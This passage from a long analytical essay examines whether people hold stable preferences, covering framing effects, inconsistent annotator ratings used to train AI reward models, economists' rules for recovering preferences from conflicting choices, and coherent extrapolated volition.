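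Comprehension could account for much of this. In the 2022 online experiment, people who scored higher on questions about the instructions were more likely to ask for independence and less likely to ask for its opposite. But the explanations in Bonn were more precise than those in Ohio, so the lower support in Bonn may have come from people who understood the rules better and noticed reasons to reject them. Transitivity offers the cleanest comparison, because both groups judged the same rule and saw much the same diagram. The 15-point gap there is large enough to matter, but it could reflect differences between the two groups of students.

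The Osnabrück experiment offers clearer evidence that reflection can lead people in different directions. But an argument, unlike a reworded question, gives a person something new to consider, and she may be right to change her mind. Her approval would be unstable in the relevant sense only if she had considered both arguments and her conclusion still depended on which one she read first.

An experiment could settle the matter by using the same axioms, lotteries and pool of participants throughout and randomly varying how the questions are asked. Some people would judge the axioms next to their opposites, and others would judge them alone. Separately, half would read about "rules" and half about "choice assistants". Each person would also read the arguments for and against each axiom, in random order. Everyone would then apply the axioms to a few new examples, to distinguish rejection from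 confusion. All participants would review all their choices, including those that followed the axioms, and one group would choose again without reading anything, to measure how often people change their answers by chance. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference in approval would require about 500 people for each version compared. Of these experiments, only the online study of independence and the one at Cornell had that many people in total.

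If confusion explains the gap between Ohio and Bonn, the gap should nearly vanish among people who apply the axioms correctly. If it remains, the researchers could bring everyone back a few weeks later, show them their earlier answers and the version they hadn't seen, and ask them to decide again. If people have settled views, their new answers shouldn't depend on which version they saw first. If the answers still did, that first version would have partly shaped what people approved of on reflection.

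## Ratings used to train AI models

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that developers of AI models rarely have the same annotator judge the same answer twice. Most of the developers' data therefore can't show whether an annotator would contradict herself, or which judgment she would keep if she did. But a few datasets contain repeated judgments, and some researchers have collected judgments of the same answers in more than one format.

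### One score for each answer

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts how often annotators will prefer answer A to answer B from the difference between the two answers' scores. Developers train the reward model by adjusting its scores until they fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty:

penalty = −ln P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

If the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher, P is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower, P is 0.27 and the penalty is 1.31. With 100 comparisons of the same two answers, random variation usually moves the share who choose A by at most 9 percentage points from the true figure, and with 10,000 by at most 1 point.

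The formula has no term for how the developers ask annotators to judge the answers. Suppose annotators choose A 73 percent of the time when they compare the two answers side by side, but A gets the higher rating only 38 percent of the time when they rate each answer separately. The comparisons imply that A scores 1 point more than B, and the ratings imply that it scores half a point less. Collecting more labels of each kind makes both figures more precise but doesn't close the gap. If the developers pool the labels, which answer scores higher depends on the mix. With equal numbers of each kind, A wins 55 percent of the time, but if three-quarters of the labels come from ratings, A wins only 47 percent of the time and B gets the higher score.

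### Rating answers and comparing them

Developers usually train on comparisons between answers, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some ask annotators how much better one answer is than the other, but then keep only which answer the annotators preferred.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for the same AI answers. They converted the ratings into comparisons by treating the answer with the higher rating as the winner. The results for 500 pairs that people judged were:

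| Result of the two formats | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie in both | 40.6% |
| A winner in one format and a tie in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that the two formats disagreed about 60 percent of the time, but most of those disagreements involved a tie. If half credit is given when only one side called a tie, the formats agreed 63.1 percent of the time. Under the same scoring, one annotator's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others using the same format 62.7 percent of the time. The disagreement between formats could therefore be mostly ordinary disagreement between annotators.

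A second result is harder to explain that way. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When human judges compared the winning answers with those of a reference model, selection by the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and selection by the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When the judges gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. The advantage of training on comparisons appeared only when the judges also made comparisons. (An AI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, had supplied the training labels, so this is only indirect evidence about human annotators.)

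Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared the formats more cleanly, using paintings instead of AI answers. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories. Each category had 50 paintings, which the same five experts both rated and compared. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons, averaging 0.80 against 0.70 for ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement. This may be partly because a five-point scale forces many of the 50 paintings into ties.

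Better agreement doesn't show that comparisons come closer to what the experts really think. Zhao and colleagues combined the two formats, using comparisons to order the paintings and the ratings that experts agreed on to fix the scale. Two ways of doing this gave almost identical scores, but the scores diverged substantially when the fixed ratings were removed. The close match therefore came largely from the decision to fix those ratings.

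Comparing two answers can also produce a winner when they barely differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two AI models as judges. When they scored answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. When they had to choose between the answers, they still picked a winner, but often changed their choice when asked again.

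Ratings also depend on which answers annotators are shown, because annotators can't express a preference about something that never varies. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared two datasets whose annotators were given the same instructions to discuss their values with an AI model. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In the other dataset, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they emphasised the environment. Researchers would learn little from PRISM about how much its annotators cared about the environment, even if each of them had a firm view.

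### The same answer on another day

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge 75 pairs of chatbot answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better".

Random noise around a fixed preference can account for these numbers. Someone who chooses A on 85 percent of occasions will give the same answer twice about 75 percent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Someone who chooses it on 70 percent of occasions will do so 58 percent of the time.

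Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this picture leaves out people who have no preference at all. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to the answers they had given to the same questions earlier. He concluded that many of them had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four categories, which they illustrate with cases from PRISM where the same person rated the same answer twice, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale:

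| Category | What lies behind the rating | What the annotator rated, and the ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a need to answer | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
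| Genuine preference | A real view, which may not be fully settled | A reply agreeing that leading an insurrection makes someone a bad person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would treat each category differently. They would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, fix tasks that produce artifacts, and ask more carefully when people construct their preferences as they answer. They would train on genuine preferences, including those on which people disagree.

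Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common each category is. The researchers also couldn't observe what the annotators were thinking. They classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such an answer, and decided that nobody could about a greeting. That is largely why they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. The person who rated "Hello" three times might have had no preference, or might have been judging friendliness one day and usefulness the next.

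### Similar prompts and two requests about a reactor

To estimate how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar items that the same annotator had rated at least 15 points apart. They used two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. A program scored how similar the texts were, with 1 meaning identical.

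| Dataset | Minimum similarity | Inconsistent pairs | Rate for the median annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.9 | 136 of 683 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 0.7 | 240 of 673 (36%) | 37% |

These rates overstate how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the rest, the annotator rated two different answers, one of which may have been better.

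PluriHarms contained only seven pairs of prompts similar enough to use. One researcher judged that three of these pairs asked for the same thing in different words. Across those three, people's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points 16.7 percent of the time. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for how to maximise a reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

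Ghafouri and colleagues say the two reactor requests are equivalent, but a reader might take the one about maximising power as a clumsy engineering question. That would be a reasonable conclusion from the wording, like that of the patient who treats a surgeon's choice of words as advice. A high similarity score doesn't rule this out, because it measures how close two texts are in overall meaning, and a few words about someone's purpose can determine whether a request is harmful.

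The differences between people's ratings seem to have more than one cause. The first reactor request averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7, so the wording moved people mostly in one direction. Another pair of requests asked how to find weaknesses in an app, one from the viewpoint of a security researcher and the other from that of someone studying the subject. Here 22 percent of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, almost as many as for the reactor requests, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so people seem to have shifted in both directions. Since nobody rated exactly the same request twice, the data can't show how much their ratings would have varied without any change of wording.

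### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people repeatedly which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed on up to eight features, such as how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many children depended on them. Each session had 60 choices. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time to make the repeats harder to recognise.

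The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own most common answer to a repeated question 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. Someone who does so 20 percent of the time will give different answers on two random occasions 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). People changed their minds at the same rate in the three-day test of chatbot answers.

People changed their answers more often when the choice was hard for them. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes are more than random noise, but the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same pattern from random noise alone. When two patients have nearly equal scores, a small random error can reverse the choice.

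Keswani and colleagues found better evidence that some people's standards changed. They inferred each person's decision rule from each session, and the rules agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. They also trained a model on one session and used it to predict choices in later ones. For the 153 least stable people, the model's errors clearly increased with time when it was trained on the first, third or fourth session. Random error around fixed scores would make these people hard to predict, but it would not make the predictions worse over time.

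The 147 most stable people changed differently, relying more and more on the feature they considered most important. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or got tired and looked for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI system should follow the later choices in the first case and perhaps ignore them in the second, but that it can't tell from the choices alone which case it is. If the hospital head gave weight to waiting times on Monday but looked only at survival by Friday, her AI system would face the same problem. It would have to ask for her reasons, although people can give sincere reasons for choices they never made.

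The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions over two weeks at most, so transplant doctors might choose more consistently. Most people who passed the attention checks dropped out before the third session, and those who stayed may have been unusually careful.

### Richer models of noise

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the reply that developers only need a better model of annotators' errors. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model. It first guesses the true preference in each comparison, then uses these guesses to estimate how often each annotator gives each label for each true preference. It then guesses the true preferences again, relying more on accurate annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The method can allow for annotators' systematic habits, such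 as calling too many ties. It also gives less weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree.

Huang and colleagues openly state their main assumption that a true preference exists for each comparison. They mean this as a statistical summary of conflicting opinions and don't claim that one answer is objectively correct. But if an annotator has no preference, the method will still treat her label as evidence of one, though perhaps weak evidence.

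Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistent annotators' ratings lean in one direction, which a standard noise model handles badly. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated requests 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. They report that, in a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five annotators, removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The detailed results show that the verdict changed for 17 prompts when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. Some of these changes may have little to do with consistency, since different panels of five will often disagree about borderline requests.

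A larger problem is that an annotator can be counted as inconsistent without contradicting herself. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much a person's ratings varied among different requests on the same theme with how much they varied among random sets of requests. Suppose two annotators rate five requests about self-harm, two of which ask how to keep someone safe. One rates all five at 90. The other rates the three dangerous requests at 90 and the two protective ones at 20. The second annotator's ratings vary more and average only 62, so she may look inconsistent and lenient, but she has only drawn a distinction that the first ignored. Removing annotators like her would make the verdicts stricter but no more genuine.

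Even if annotators really do differ in leniency, developers could correct for it by adding a term to the noise models for how strict each annotator is, and subtracting it. Correcting the ratings is harder when the method of asking shifts everyone in the same direction, as the wording may have done with the reactor requests. If the format leads every annotator to favour the same answer, a model that estimates reliability from agreement will rate them all as highly reliable.

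Developers could collect labels in both formats and add a term for each one. In the earlier example, A beat B by 1 point in comparisons and lost by 0.5 points in ratings. Let t be the true difference and let c and s be the distortions from comparing and from rating separately:

t + c = 1

t + s = −0.5

In these equations, c is 1.5 points larger than s, but t could have any value. A is better if comparisons are undistorted (t = 1), and B is better if ratings are undistorted (t = −0.5). More labels can't settle which is right, so the developers would have to decide which format to trust, or find out which answer annotators stand by when they see both results.

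### Teaching annotators how to judge

Clearer tasks might prevent the conflict from arising. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to make people's judgments fit the formula that a training method assumes. Participants learned a simple driving game in which each move subtracted one point, a coin added one and reaching the destination added 50. They then compared pairs of short drives.

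There are at least two sensible ways to judge a drive. One is to add up the points it earned, and the other is to ask how far its moves fell short of the best available ones. A driver who picks up a coin while heading away from the destination may do well by the first standard and badly by the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer people towards one standard or the other in three ways:

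| Method | People in each group | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant number beside each drive | 39 to 43 | Clear shift towards either standard |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Clear shift towards either standard |
| Change the wording of the question | 9 | Small shift, statistically clear only for points earned |

In the wording experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were about which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". Because these questions are about different things, a person can answer them differently without contradicting herself. With the neutral question, she has to choose her own standard, so specifying one could remove some of the apparent inconsistency.

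Steering people's answers can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with an element of chance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked another group which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to make them think about where each drive was likely to lead. Instead, the group's answers moved significantly towards what would be expected if they were judging the quality of the decisions.

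In this experiment, the researchers could independently check whether the new answers were better, because they had taught everyone how many points each event was worth. They trained a system on the answers and measured how well it played. In most conditions, the system reached near-perfect play more often when people had been steered towards the standard that the training method assumed. This is good evidence of better measurement, although training people to add up points made the results worse.

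Annotators who judge AI answers usually have no scoring table in mind, which makes a rise in agreement much harder to interpret. Suppose a hospital trains its staff to rank surgical plans only by the years of life they would save. The staff's rankings will agree more closely, and a reward model will predict them better. If the staff cared only about years of life, the training has helped them express that. If they also cared about patients who had waited longest, the training has removed that concern from the data. Agreement rises in both cases, so to tell the cases apart, someone would have to show staff members plans where the rule conflicts with their untrained judgment and ask whether they would keep the rule.

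## Rules for recovering a preference from conflicting choices

Developers who get one winner from comparisons and another from ratings have to decide which to believe. Economists who advise governments have the same problem. They would normally judge a pension policy by whether it gives workers what they prefer, but workers' choices depend on the default. Several economists have proposed rules for turning conflicting choices into a ranking. Each rule rests on an assumption that no one can confirm from the choices alone.

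### Ranking only what never conflicts

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) respects a person's choices where they agree and treats the rest as ambiguous, without trying to work out what she really wants. It ranks option x above option y only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame.

Suppose the hospital head must choose between a newer operation, an older one and no treatment. Her AI system has asked her about every combination of these options under two wordings, and each time she picked the available option that comes highest in this table:

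| Wording | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rates | Newer | Older | No treatment |
| Death rates | Older | Newer | No treatment |

She always picks an operation over no treatment when one is available, so both operations rank above no treatment. She has picked each operation over the other, so the rule leaves those two unranked. The system can therefore rule out sending patients home, but it can't choose between the operations.

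Suppose it tries a third wording, which starts with the painful recovery from the newer operation, and she ranks the options older, no treatment, newer. The newer operation no longer ranks above no treatment. A fourth wording starts with the risks of the older operation, and she ranks them newer, no treatment, older. The rule now no longer ranks any option above another. Adding a frame can remove a ranking but can't add one, because "never" is harder to satisfy across more frames.

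Bernheim and Rangel warn that choices might become "essentially useless as a normative guide" if an economist included every conceivable situation. They therefore allow her to leave out some choices, such as those made under a confusing or manipulative frame, but they want her to state and defend her reasons. Two economists who leave out different choices can end up with different rankings.

The rule can handle circular preferences. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. When all three are available, she still has to pick one, say A. Because she picked A when C was available, the rule does not rank C above A. The rule never ranks options in a complete circle, because every option would then have to go unpicked whenever the one above it was available, and she could pick nothing from the full list. A planner who follows the rule is therefore safe from money pumps.

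To apply the rule, someone has to decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so colour is a property of the car. When a person chooses is part of the act of choosing, so they would treat it as part of the frame. They accept that economists will disagree about what counts as a frame.

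The rule settles more choices when frames have small effects. Ben wanted 80 cents to hear the 60-second noise, but would have wanted 50 cents if he had been asked Anna's opening question. Under the rule, he is better off hearing the noise for more than 80 cents and worse off hearing it for less than 50. Between those amounts, the rule doesn't settle whether he is better or worse off. If a random number barely changes what someone would pay for wine, the unsettled range is narrow.

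### Using the people whom the frame does not move

Bernheim and Rangel's rule needs one person's choices under every frame, but researchers often see each person choose only once. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what researchers can learn from the totals for two groups.

Let a be the share who choose x when the frame favours the alternative, and b the share who choose x when the frame favours x. Assume that the frame never pushes anyone in the opposite direction. Anyone who chooses x against the frame would then also choose it with the frame's help, so a is the share who would choose x either way. By the same reasoning, 1 − b is the share who would reject x either way. Together these two groups are the consistent people, and the share of them who prefer x is

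a / (a + 1 − b)

In the disease problem, 22 percent chose the certain programme when the wording was about deaths, and 72 percent when it was about lives saved. The formula gives

0.22 / (0.22 + 1 − 0.72) = 0.22 / 0.50 = 0.44

So 22 percent of people would choose the certain programme under either wording, 28 percent would choose the risky one under either wording, and the other 50 percent would switch with the wording. Of the half who choose consistently, 44 percent prefer the certain programme.

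This depends on four assumptions:

- The frame doesn't change what people prefer.
- The two groups are alike, as they should be if chance decides who sees which frame.
- People who would choose the same option under both frames really prefer it.
- Nobody moves against the frame.

The first assumption fails if the wording tells people something relevant about the options, as a surgeon's choice of words might. The third fails if the same bias affects people under both frames. For example, a worker might decline a pension under either default because she gives too little weight to her old age.

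The fourth assumption is doubtful too. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same bets in two ways, 21 of 205 people moved against the frame. If 10 percent did the same in the disease problem, they would be included in both the 22 and the 28 percent. Removing them leaves 12 and 18 percent, and the estimate falls from 44 to 40 percent. Counting people who move against the frame always pulls the estimate towards 50 percent, so without that assumption, 44 percent is only an upper limit.

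The formula leaves out the half of people whose choices follow the wording. If they all have a preference, the share of the whole population who prefer the certain programme could be from 22 to 72 percent. Without the fourth assumption, the range widens to 0 to 94 percent.

Goldin and Reck applied their method to the company that Madrian and Shea had studied. In their sample, 49.1 percent of employees joined the pension plan when they had to sign up, and 85.9 percent when the company enrolled them automatically. The formula implies that 63.2 percent of employees were consistent and that 77.7 percent of those wanted to be in the plan. What the rest wanted depends on why they followed the default:

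| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They keep the default when switching would gain them too little | 56.1% | 69.2% |

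The estimate in the second row is probably too high, because groups with more consistent employees also had more who wanted to join. But all three specific assumptions imply that a clear majority wanted to be in the plan, which is good evidence for the policy if the default did not change what people wanted. Goldin and Reck doubt that employees took the default as advice, since those hired earlier did not move to the default contribution rate. This is only partly reassuring, because some of them seem to have followed the company's choice of fund.

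To learn about some of the people who follow a frame, Goldin and Reck also suggest making the decision easier for a random group and seeing whose choices become consistent. In their invented example, customers decide whether to let a company use their personal data. At first, 75 percent of customers are consistent, and 53 percent of those want to share their data. After a change such as simpler privacy controls, 95 percent are consistent, but only 25 percent of the newly consistent customers want to share. The method assumes that the change reveals preferences without altering them. If customers construct their preferences as they choose, the simpler controls could have helped produce the new answers.

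Some researchers think that people whose choices follow the frame have no preference that a policy should respect. Goldin and Reck note that, on this view, the analysis ends with the figure for consistent people, because the others have no preferences to recover.

### Taking out the errors

Another approach is to work out what a person would have chosen if she had made no mistakes. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this preference purification and criticise it.

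They accept that it works in some cases. If two suppliers sell identical electricity and a household picks the more expensive one, we can safely assume the household would rather pay less. In other cases, there is no clear standard for identifying the mistake. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Receiving a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we still can't tell which price is the mistake.

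In 2001, Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues proposed a method for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about medical risks, but the answers conflict. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then removes the extra weight on losses and the distorted weights on probabilities, which Bleichrodt and his colleagues regard as biases.

Removing these two biases can still leave a preference undecided. In the disease problem, the reversal would remain, because it depended on neither bias in the earlier calculation. To get a single answer, someone would also have to decide whether to count lives saved, starting from 600 deaths, or lives lost, starting from no deaths.

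Infante and colleagues object mainly that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. But these facts may not settle which is better overall, and if they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is in front. Even if rationality did require him to rank the two, he might have to invent a ranking, and then nobody could claim that Joe had held it all along.

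They make a similar point about the Allais paradox. A purifier treats people who give Allais's answers as if they had misjudged the probabilities. But the experimenter has told them the probabilities, and they would presumably say 1 percent if someone asked them how likely a 1 percent outcome was.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purification doesn't require an inner agent who reasons perfectly. This may answer the psychological objection, but it doesn't show which of two conflicting choices is the mistake, since Savage could have made his answers fit together by changing either one.

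Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest version, in which the doctor makes the patient's answers consistent to reach a decision but doesn't claim to have found the patient's true preferences. An AI system could do the same, provided it didn't report the result as what the person had approved.

### Better off by their own judgment

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges in their book *Nudge*, say that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* (Sunstein, 2017) applies this standard to three kinds of case. In the first, people have a clear preference and the nudge helps them satisfy it. In the second, they have trouble with self-control and the nudge helps them overcome it. In the third and hardest, people would be content with the results of two or more different nudges, or the nudge itself shapes what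 they prefer afterwards. The seriously ill patients who were highly satisfied with every version of the advance directive seem to belong to this third kind.

For the hardest cases, Sunstein suggests investigating people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people usually select when they must choose actively. Active choice worked well for pension saving but is less convincing for the advance directive, where the blank form may have been a third frame.

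Sugden objects that the standard can't settle these cases. He gives the example of Thomas, a patient who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor nudges him (quoted in Collins, *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*). If Thomas's judgment afterwards is what counts, any nudge that changes his decision makes him better off. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), a summary of the debate, gives Sugden's more general point that if a person's judgments depend on the context, they can't determine which context to put him in. The hospital head's AI system could likewise get her approval with either wording, and she might be satisfied each time.

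Sugden proposes valuing people's opportunities instead of the satisfaction of their preferences. As Infante and colleagues explain, this respects what people choose without requiring a consistent preference behind it. A cafeteria that sells both cake and fruit gives Joe more opportunity than one that sells only fruit, even if he takes whichever is in front. Joe may know that he chooses this way and still want both to be available.

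This avoids guessing what Joe really wants, but it doesn't settle what the cafeteria should put in front. It helps even less when a system must carry out a single plan on someone's behalf. The system can show the hospital head more plans, but she still has to choose one, and the system still has to describe them.

### Three tests for flawed choices

Bernheim and Rangel's rule becomes more useful if economists can identify and exclude flawed choices, and purification depends on doing so. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) used experiments with more than 4,000 people to compare three ways of identifying these choices. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information as the chooser, full knowledge of the chooser's goals and perfect powers of calculation would choose differently.

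In the main experiment by Bernheim and colleagues, 999 people chose between safer and riskier options, such as a sure $14 or a 50 percent chance of $30. The sure sum was $1 above the lottery's average payout in about half of the questions that offered one and $1 below it in the rest, so people who cared only about the average would have taken it about half the time. Participants took it about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers divided both chances by five, giving a 20 percent chance of $14 or a 10 percent chance of $30, participants chose the safer option less often, although under expected utility theory this change should make no difference.

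In one test, people filled in a table of each option's chances and prizes, and their choice counted as flawed if they got the table wrong. In another, they said how confident they were in the choice. The last test used questions that involved no risk, to see whether the same pattern appeared. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but people had to calculate it, for instance as 0.5 × $30. Taking the smaller amount was an error, so if people seemed just as "cautious" here, their caution about real lotteries might be an error too.

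| Test | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | People took the sure sum 75% of the time when their tables were right and 67% when they were wrong | Caution is not a mistake |
| Confidence | The safe option made up 43% of choices with confidence below 50 out of 100, and 78% of the others | Taking the risk is the mistake |
| Matching pattern | People took the sure sum 76% of the time in lotteries, and the matching option 64% of the time when there was no risk | Caution is the mistake |

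An economist who trusted the confidence test would throw out many of the risky choices and conclude that people dislike risk even more than they seem to. One who trusted the matching test would discount the cautious choices.

To explain these results, Bernheim and colleagues then asked another 600 people to rate eight possible reasons for being less than fully confident. For 87 percent of the lottery choices they examined, a top-rated reason had nothing to do with having chosen badly. The most common was that the chosen lottery might not pay out, which was top-rated for half of the choices. For only 22 percent of the choices, a top-rated reason suggested that the person could have chosen better. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because reasons could tie.) Low confidence is therefore a poor sign that people think they have made a mistake.

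The matching test had a different problem. Some people thought its risk-free questions involved risk. In a version where people filled in the tables before choosing, those who made this error took the "safe" option 71 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for everyone else. They seem to have applied their ordinary attitude to risk where there was no risk, which doesn't show that the attitude itself is a mistake.

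The understanding test was more reliable, but it missed about a quarter of the plain errors in the questions without risk. It also can't show that someone has the wrong goals. Bernheim and colleagues give the example of a person who knows everything about the health effects of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, so no further fact would prove her wrong. An AI system could use the test to discover that the hospital head had misread a survival rate. But if she has understood everything and still answers both ways, the test gives no reason to discard either answer.

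### Incomplete preferences

One of the eight reasons for low confidence was that a person's preferences are "fuzzy", because she sees more than one right way to think about what she wants. Her preference may then be incomplete, meaning she ranks some pairs of options but not others. The hospital head might firmly prefer either operation to no treatment but have no preference between the two.

This is different from indifference. If she were indifferent between the operations, a slightly shorter hospital stay after the newer one would be enough to make her prefer it. But if she hasn't decided how to weigh better treatment against letting surgeons practise on patients, a slightly shorter stay may not settle the choice. Infante and colleagues point out that even the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, doesn't claim that sound reasoning must rank every pair of options. So she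 could still be undecided after all her errors were corrected.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves a pair unranked whether the person has no preference between the two options or has one that some frame hides. But a researcher can measure how far the ambiguity extends by changing the options until the frame stops mattering. In the disease problem, suppose the risky programme keeps its one-third chance of saving all 600 people, while the number saved by the certain programme varies. The value function from prospect theory, with the probabilities taken at face value, predicts these choices for a typical person:

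| People saved by the certain programme | Wording about lives saved | Wording about deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 172 or fewer | Risky | Risky |
| 173 to 221 | Certain | Risky |
| 222 or more | Certain | Certain |

Tversky and Kahneman's figure of 200 falls in the middle row. For someone who fits this model, an AI system could choose between the programmes in the other two rows without taking the wording into account.

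A person with no preference at all would have no such limits and would follow the wording however much the options changed. An annotator rating replies to "Hello" may come close to this, at least while all the replies are polite. The half of people who follow the wording in the disease problem probably do have limits. Hardly any of them would give up a programme certain to save 500 people for a one-third chance of saving 600, however the choice was worded. Goldin and Reck's formula leaves these people out because they answer the original question inconsistently, but they may have firm answers to many similar questions.

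## AI alignment proposals that aim at what people would endorse on reflection

The economists' rules start from choices people have already made, whereas some alignment researchers want an AI system to act on the choices people would make if they knew more and thought for longer. That could resolve the hospital head's conflict. If she would settle on one answer after weighing both descriptions of the operation, the system could predict that answer and follow it. If her answer would depend on how she reflected, the system needs a rule for what to do next.

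### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he mistakenly thinks the diamond is inside. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, where the diamond is. Yudkowsky wants a very powerful AI to act on the volition of humanity as a whole, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together".

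To work this out, the AI needs a procedure that starts from a model of people's minds and predicts what they would want. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the dynamic, and he names three things it should measure:

- Spread is how unpredictable or random a person's volition is.
- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself. Someone's volition is muddled if she wouldn't want a banana once she had one, but would complain if she didn't get one.
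- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. Fred's is short, because he would agree as soon as he learned where the diamond was.

Suppose the AI simulates the hospital head thinking about the newer operation for a month. She approves whenever she reads the survival rate first and refuses whenever she reads the death rate first. If the AI can't tell which she would read first, her volition has a lot of spread. If she would regret either decision, it is muddled. Yudkowsky counts both as chaos, and when there is too much of it, a young AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it shuts down safely. He also suggests that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, although later in the same paper he doubts whether the first version should include such rules. His later summary, *Coherent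 extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, has the AI act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree.

The proposal therefore takes a starting procedure as given and uses it to find out which questions people would have settled answers to, without assuming that they would have one for every question.

The AI can only detect spread across the things it varies. If the programmers always have the simulated hospital head read the survival rate first, she approves in every run and the measured spread is zero. The AI would then be confident of an answer that came from the programmers' choice of order. To avoid this, the programmers would have to vary the order, the wording and anything else that shouldn't matter, and someone would have to decide what shouldn't matter. Economists who use Bernheim and Rangel's rule have to make the same decision.

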